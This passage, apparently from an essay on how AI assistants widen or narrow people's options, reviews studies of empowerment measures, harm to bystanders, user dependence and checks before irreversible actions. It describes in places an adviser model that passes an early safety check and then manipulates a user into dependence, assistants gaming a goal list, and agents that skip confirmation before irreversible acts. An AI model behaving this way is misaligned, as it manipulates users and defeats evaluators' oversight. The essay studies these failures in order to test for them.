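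Eighteen people then tried to solve a programming problem, first alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One assistant followed the rule. The other had no special training and could suggest at most 20 tokens at a time. Seventy-eight percent of participants said they would enjoy using the rule-following assistant more. They accepted 8.08 percent of its suggestions and 6.18 percent of the other's. But it made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333, so people accepted roughly 17 of its suggestions and 21 of the other's. Since it didn't write more of their code, they seem to have liked it because it interrupted them less.

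The assistant in this study used a threshold (η) of 4 because people in a pilot had preferred that setting. At this threshold, a suggestion can continue until the probability of the whole run falls to one in sixteen, so it can pass several real decisions before stopping.

### What predictability leaves out

The coding rule assumes that a choice matters little if it is easy to predict. This is reasonable for routine code, but adaptive preferences can make the most important choices in a person's life predictable.

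Suppose a similar assistant helps a woman fill in a form that asks what training she would like. Nearly every woman in her district has answered "farming", so the model gives that answer a probability of 95 percent. This is above the 80 percent limit, so the assistant writes "farming" for her. She can delete the word, but the assistant has answered the question she had most reason to think about.

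Ellis and colleagues suggest that future assistants could take predictable actions automatically. An assistant that renewed a farmer's loan every spring would save her time, but she would lose the yearly occasion to consider doing something else.

The study also provides little evidence about a programmer's options outside the editor. A test of whether the assistant had widened them would need to examine whether she could now get a better job, take on projects she couldn't do before, or still write a program without it.

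### A robot that unlocks a door

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) tested an earlier version of their measure of power, which rises with the number of goals a person could reliably reach. In a small grid, a locked door separated a simulated person from the square she wanted to reach. The robot was not told which square that was, so it counted every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then move out of the way. A reward for opening the door alone would not have favored moving out of the way.

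The experiment shows that this objective can lead a robot to a useful sequence of actions that nobody specified. But the case was easy because there was only one person, she had no reason to want the door locked, and the designers supplied both the list of goals and the method for predicting her behaviour. Heitzig and Potham left tests of their 2026 measure to a companion paper.

### When helping one person hurts another

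In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander to the user and assistant, and placed all three in grids of 25 squares with walls and movable boxes. The assistant learned to serve only the user, either by maximising her effective empowerment or by inferring her goal and helping her reach it. They measured how much the bystander's actions influenced what happened over the next three steps, and compared this with the bystander's influence when the assistant moved at random. The table shows how often the bystander lost influence in 100 random layouts for each row.

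| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants received no reward for harming the bystander. In one layout, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander started out trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because the user never needed that corner.

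An assistant that inferred the user's goal often froze the bystander to keep it out of the user's way. The empowerment maximiser did this less often, perhaps because it assumed the bystander would be moving when it calculated the user's influence.

The random assistant is an imperfect baseline because it may sometimes free a trapped bystander by accident. A bystander who does worse with a trained assistant than with a random one may therefore be no worse off than with no assistant at all.

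Even so, the result matters for families. If a husband's assistant manages the household's money and appointments to maximize his flexibility, his wife may find that the savings are tied up and the car is never free when she could go to work. In Sen's model of the household, this would weaken her fallback position and could reduce her share of everything else, even though the assistant never acted against her.

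Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested this in 106 layouts where an assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of the layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. A sum can also hide a large loss to one person, so Nussbaum would want each person's empowerment reported separately.

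### Influence over things nobody wants

An assistant can also increase a user's empowerment in ways that are no use to her. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. The assistant can give her either a board of seven switches that affect nothing she cares about or controls that let her reach any one of the four goals.

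With the board, she can flip one switch or none at each of three steps. She has eight options each time, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. With the useful controls, she can reach one of four goals at one of three times, or reach none, which gives only 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximised her empowerment would therefore choose the board and leave all four goals out of reach.

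Ruiz-Serra and colleagues built this case to make the measures disagree. In 50,000 situations they generated at random, where every outcome was a possible goal, the measures agreed more closely. The correlation they report implies that empowerment and a score based on goal attainment would rank a pair of situations the same way about 79 percent of the time. That may be good enough for a rough comparison, but an assistant that searches hard for the highest score is likely to find the cases where the measures disagree.

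The two versions of empowerment also reward different behaviour. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) compares a hiker on a mountain peak, who could take any of several trails, with a hiker already walking down one of them. The first hiker has high potential empowerment, the paper's term for the channel capacity, and the second has high effective empowerment.

Ji and colleagues proved that, in worlds with a limited number of separate states, high potential empowerment guarantees a person some ability to adapt to a new goal if her possible goals are spread evenly in all directions. If they are concentrated in a few directions, a position with high empowerment may not help her at all. Human goals are probably concentrated, since people care much more about having work and friends than about the exact location of every object in a room.

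Potential empowerment, unlike effective empowerment, counts options a person never uses, but Ji and colleagues know of no method that maximises it at scale in complex settings. Designers who need a working system therefore tend to use effective empowerment, as Ellis and colleagues did, despite its weakness with adaptive preferences.

### Whose goals, and whose behaviour

Measures of goal attainment avoid the problem of the useless switches, but they depend on a list of possible goals. Heitzig and Potham expect that designers could derive this list from language models, which learn from data what people generally want. If the data come mainly from people with few options, the list will reflect those few options. If it includes farming and weaving but not teaching, a woman who can do both listed jobs has 1 bit of power. She still has 1 bit after a college opens and trains her neighbours as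 teachers, so the assistant gains nothing by telling her about the college.

An assistant that could influence the list of goals might manipulate it, for example by adding trivial variations of goals the person can already reach. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot which maximises goal attainment can game the choice of goals in this way. Fixing the list in advance would prevent that, but somebody would still have to choose the goals well. People who have left the village or lived in other ways could suggest goals that nobody there has pursued.

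The model of human behaviour can cause the same failure even if teaching is on the list. Heitzig and Potham's measure estimates how likely a woman would be to become a teacher if she wanted to, and the estimate depends on how the system predicts she would act. Suppose the system learned to predict behaviour from women who lived far from any college and hardly ever applied. It might then predict that a woman who wanted to teach would apply only 5 percent of the time.

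If the new college admits 60 percent of applicants and the assistant puts her chance of applying at 0.05, her estimated chance of getting in is 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03. Help with the application would raise the admission rate to 90 percent, but her estimated chance only to 0.045. Since the measure squares these chances, the help seems to add about 0.001. If she is in fact certain to apply, it adds 0.81 − 0.36 = 0.45, or 400 times as much. The assistant undervalues the help because it treats her low chance of applying as a limit in her, when it was an effect of having no college.

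Such errors could be large with real people. In the Kolkata experiment, about three times as many women started the most flexible home job as started the office job. A system with data only on the office offers would therefore have badly underestimated how many women could take paid work.

Assuming that she would behave like a woman in the city also fails, because her brother may really stop her from applying, and the system would then count an option she doesn't have. The system needs information on why people in its data didn't act, and it should predict how a woman would behave after someone had told her about the college and helped her with the obstacles.

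### Options that cause trouble

A very long menu can make it harder to choose well, so a robot that maximised power in Heitzig and Potham's sense would limit the number of options it offered. The programmers' preference for the assistant that made fewer suggestions also supports limiting options.

Options can also expose people to pressure. Suppose an assistant lets a woman transfer money from her phone at any hour. She could once tell her brother-in-law that the bank was closed, but now he can stand beside her until she sends the money. The assistant would detect this loss only if its model of the world included him. News about the college could also cause trouble if her husband reads her messages, so the assistant should first ask how she wants to receive it.

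Dependence is harder to see, because people may enjoy it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic, where some of the team work. They looked for conversations that might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases. In some of these, users spent 50 to 100 or more exchanges asking for complete romantic messages, with emojis, and for how many hours to wait before replying. Some who sent such messages later regretted them and felt that the words weren't their own.

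Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe risk more often than to conversations in general. A company that judged its assistant by ratings could therefore miss the problem or make it worse.

These findings don't establish that anyone lost a capability. Sharma and colleagues deliberately measure what happens to a user, not what she is able to do. Somebody who sends a scripted message may still be able to write her own, and testing that would require seeing how she manages without the script.

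A single test before release may not catch dependence. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) describes a simple model in which a person repeatedly chooses between a hard task she values and an easier alternative. On her own, she always does the hard task. An adviser can send messages that make her more dependent on it, though they immediately lower her approval slightly. At first it has no influence over her, so it passes a safety check. If it gives enough weight to the future, its influence can then grow until it can direct her to the easier task almost every time. No real assistant has to behave like this, but the model gives evaluators a reason to repeat the test after people have used a system for some months.

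### Children and irreversible acts

Governments require some things of children that they leave optional for adults, so an assistant may need to treat a child differently. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests how well AI assistants support human agency. Its section on encouraging learning deducts seven points from an assistant that gives a complete solution and four from one that doesn't ask guiding questions.

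Requiring practice is sensible for a nine-year-old learning long division, because she can't acquire the skill without it. But an assistant that quizzed an accountant who wanted a quick answer would be requiring a functioning she had declined, unless she had said she wanted to learn.

An assistant should warn an adult who asks for something irreversible and give her a chance to reconsider, but it should normally do as she decides. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) examined when ten AI models would check with the user before acting. Many of its 156 scenarios came in pairs that differed in one feature, such as whether the model would move a file to the trash or delete it permanently. The models went ahead less often when they couldn't undo the action, by 17 to 63 percentage points depending on the model.

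Those figures come from asking the models to judge a proposed action. When the models had to carry out the tasks with tools, they all stopped to ask less often than their judgements implied. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5 to 4.2 percent. But three models followed explicit written rules almost perfectly, so a designer would do better to state a rule about irreversible acts than to rely on the model to infer one.

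The scenarios involved things like files, calendars and purchases, which are much less serious than selling a family's land. The same rule would still work for a woman who asked her assistant to arrange such a sale. The assistant should explain what she could not undo, ask her to confirm, and then proceed.

### Doubts about capacity

A person with advanced dementia may need someone else to exercise some of her capabilities for her. Letting an assistant decide by itself which users need this would be risky, because few do and the assistant will make mistakes.

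Suppose 10 of 1,000 adult users are unable to make a certain decision. The system flags nine of them, but also flags 10 percent of everyone else, which is 99 people. Eleven of every twelve flags are wrong. People who write with difficulty or make unusual choices would probably be wrongly flagged most often, and they include many of the people whose options most need widening.

A flag should therefore only slow the conversation at first. The assistant could use simpler words, suggest waiting a day, or ask whether she would like to talk to someone she trusts. It should not treat her disagreement with its advice as evidence that she can't decide for herself.

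Deference is also poor evidence. Sharma and colleagues point out that some adults willingly let others take charge, and that this is harmless as long as they still see their situation accurately and act on their own values. For example, a tired woman who tells an assistant to choose what she cooks tonight has made a competent decision.

### Who decides, and how to object

Someone outside the conversation should decide whether a lasting exception applies. For children, the law can set ages, and parents can adjust the rules within limits. For an adult, the decision should follow the existing legal procedure for determining capacity, with a doctor's evidence where appropriate. The person who pays for the account should have no such power over another adult, because a husband could use it to have his wife declared incompetent. The company that runs the assistant also has a conflict of interest,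 since restricting a user may be cheaper than helping her.

Parents' control needs limits because the exception for children exists to protect their later freedom. A father might instruct an assistant to hide all mention of secondary school from his fifteen-year-old daughter. The assistant should refuse, and should also tell her how to get help if her family is arranging a marriage she doesn't want.

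The assistant should tell the person what it will not do, who imposed the restriction, why, and when it ends, because she can't contest a restriction she doesn't know about. She should be able to appeal to someone who had no part in the decision. She should also be able to do this without going through the assistant, because its own misjudgement may be what she is complaining about.

Whoever wants the restriction should have to justify it. Until the appeal is over, the assistant should avoid steps that are hard to reverse. The restriction also needs regular review, because a severely depressed woman may recover and a child will grow up.

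### Checks an evaluator could run

An evaluator could test for these failures by changing one thing at a time and watching what the assistant does.

| What to change | What a good assistant does |
|---|---|
| The user's record, so that the system expects her to decline a new option | Tells her about the option anyway |
| Whether other options were open when she made her past choices | Is less sure of her preferences if they were closed |
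| The goals people bring, including some from outside the designer's list | Helps with those goals too |
| Whether she still has the assistant, after months of use | Leaves her able to do at least what she could before |
| Whether the assistant is present, for other members of her household | Doesn't narrow their options to widen hers |
| Her age, or whether she could undo the act | Adjusts its help and tells her how to object |

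Comparing pairs in this way is more informative than an overall score. Pochampally wrote a crude rule that looked for risky words. It agreed with human judges more often than eight of the ten models did, but its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs that differed in one important feature. An assistant could also score well on average while ignoring whether a person ever had a choice.

The first check in the table matters most for adaptive preferences. An evaluator could simulate 200 women in identical circumstances but with different records, so that the assistant estimates a 50 percent chance that each woman in one half wants to teach and a 5 percent chance for each woman in the other half. If a college then opens and the assistant tells 90 women in the first group about it but only 20 in the second, it is withholding the news from the women who have had the least reason to consider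 teaching.

The evaluator should also test what the assistant does after it tells the women in the second group about the college. Some of them should show interest, to see whether the assistant helps them as much as it helps the others. Some should turn the idea down after a trial lesson, to check that the assistant then lets the matter drop, since repeatedly bringing up the college would be steering.

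Tests with simulated women can show how a system treats a record, but not how real people respond. To find that out, researchers could randomly assign real women different versions of an assistant, as the Kolkata researchers did with job offers. Some months later, they could switch the assistant off, offer all the women the same new opportunity, and compare how many in each group took it up. They should also ask those who refused whether anybody had stopped them.

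Companies can monitor part of this from their own records. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a calculation with two inputs: the share of sessions in which users achieve what they are pursuing (P), and the share of all listed goals that an average session satisfies, intended or not (q). The result, in bits, is

P × log₂(P/q) + (1 − P) × log₂((1 − P)/(1 − q))

This number is a lower bound on how much outcomes depend on users' goals. Suppose an average session satisfies two of ten listed goals, so q is 0.2. If users get what they want 80 percent of the time, P is 0.8 and the result is 1.2 bits. If an update cuts P to 0.5, the result falls to about 0.3 bits, which gives the company a warning even if users still rate the assistant highly. The evaluator has to check that P is above q, because the result is also positive when users get what they want less often than they would by chance. Ruiz-Serra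 and colleagues advise against training a system on this number, since that would make it unreliable as a measurement.

The calculation covers only goals that people have pursued. A woman who has never tried to become a teacher can't fail at it, so her records could look perfect even if the assistant kept the college from her.
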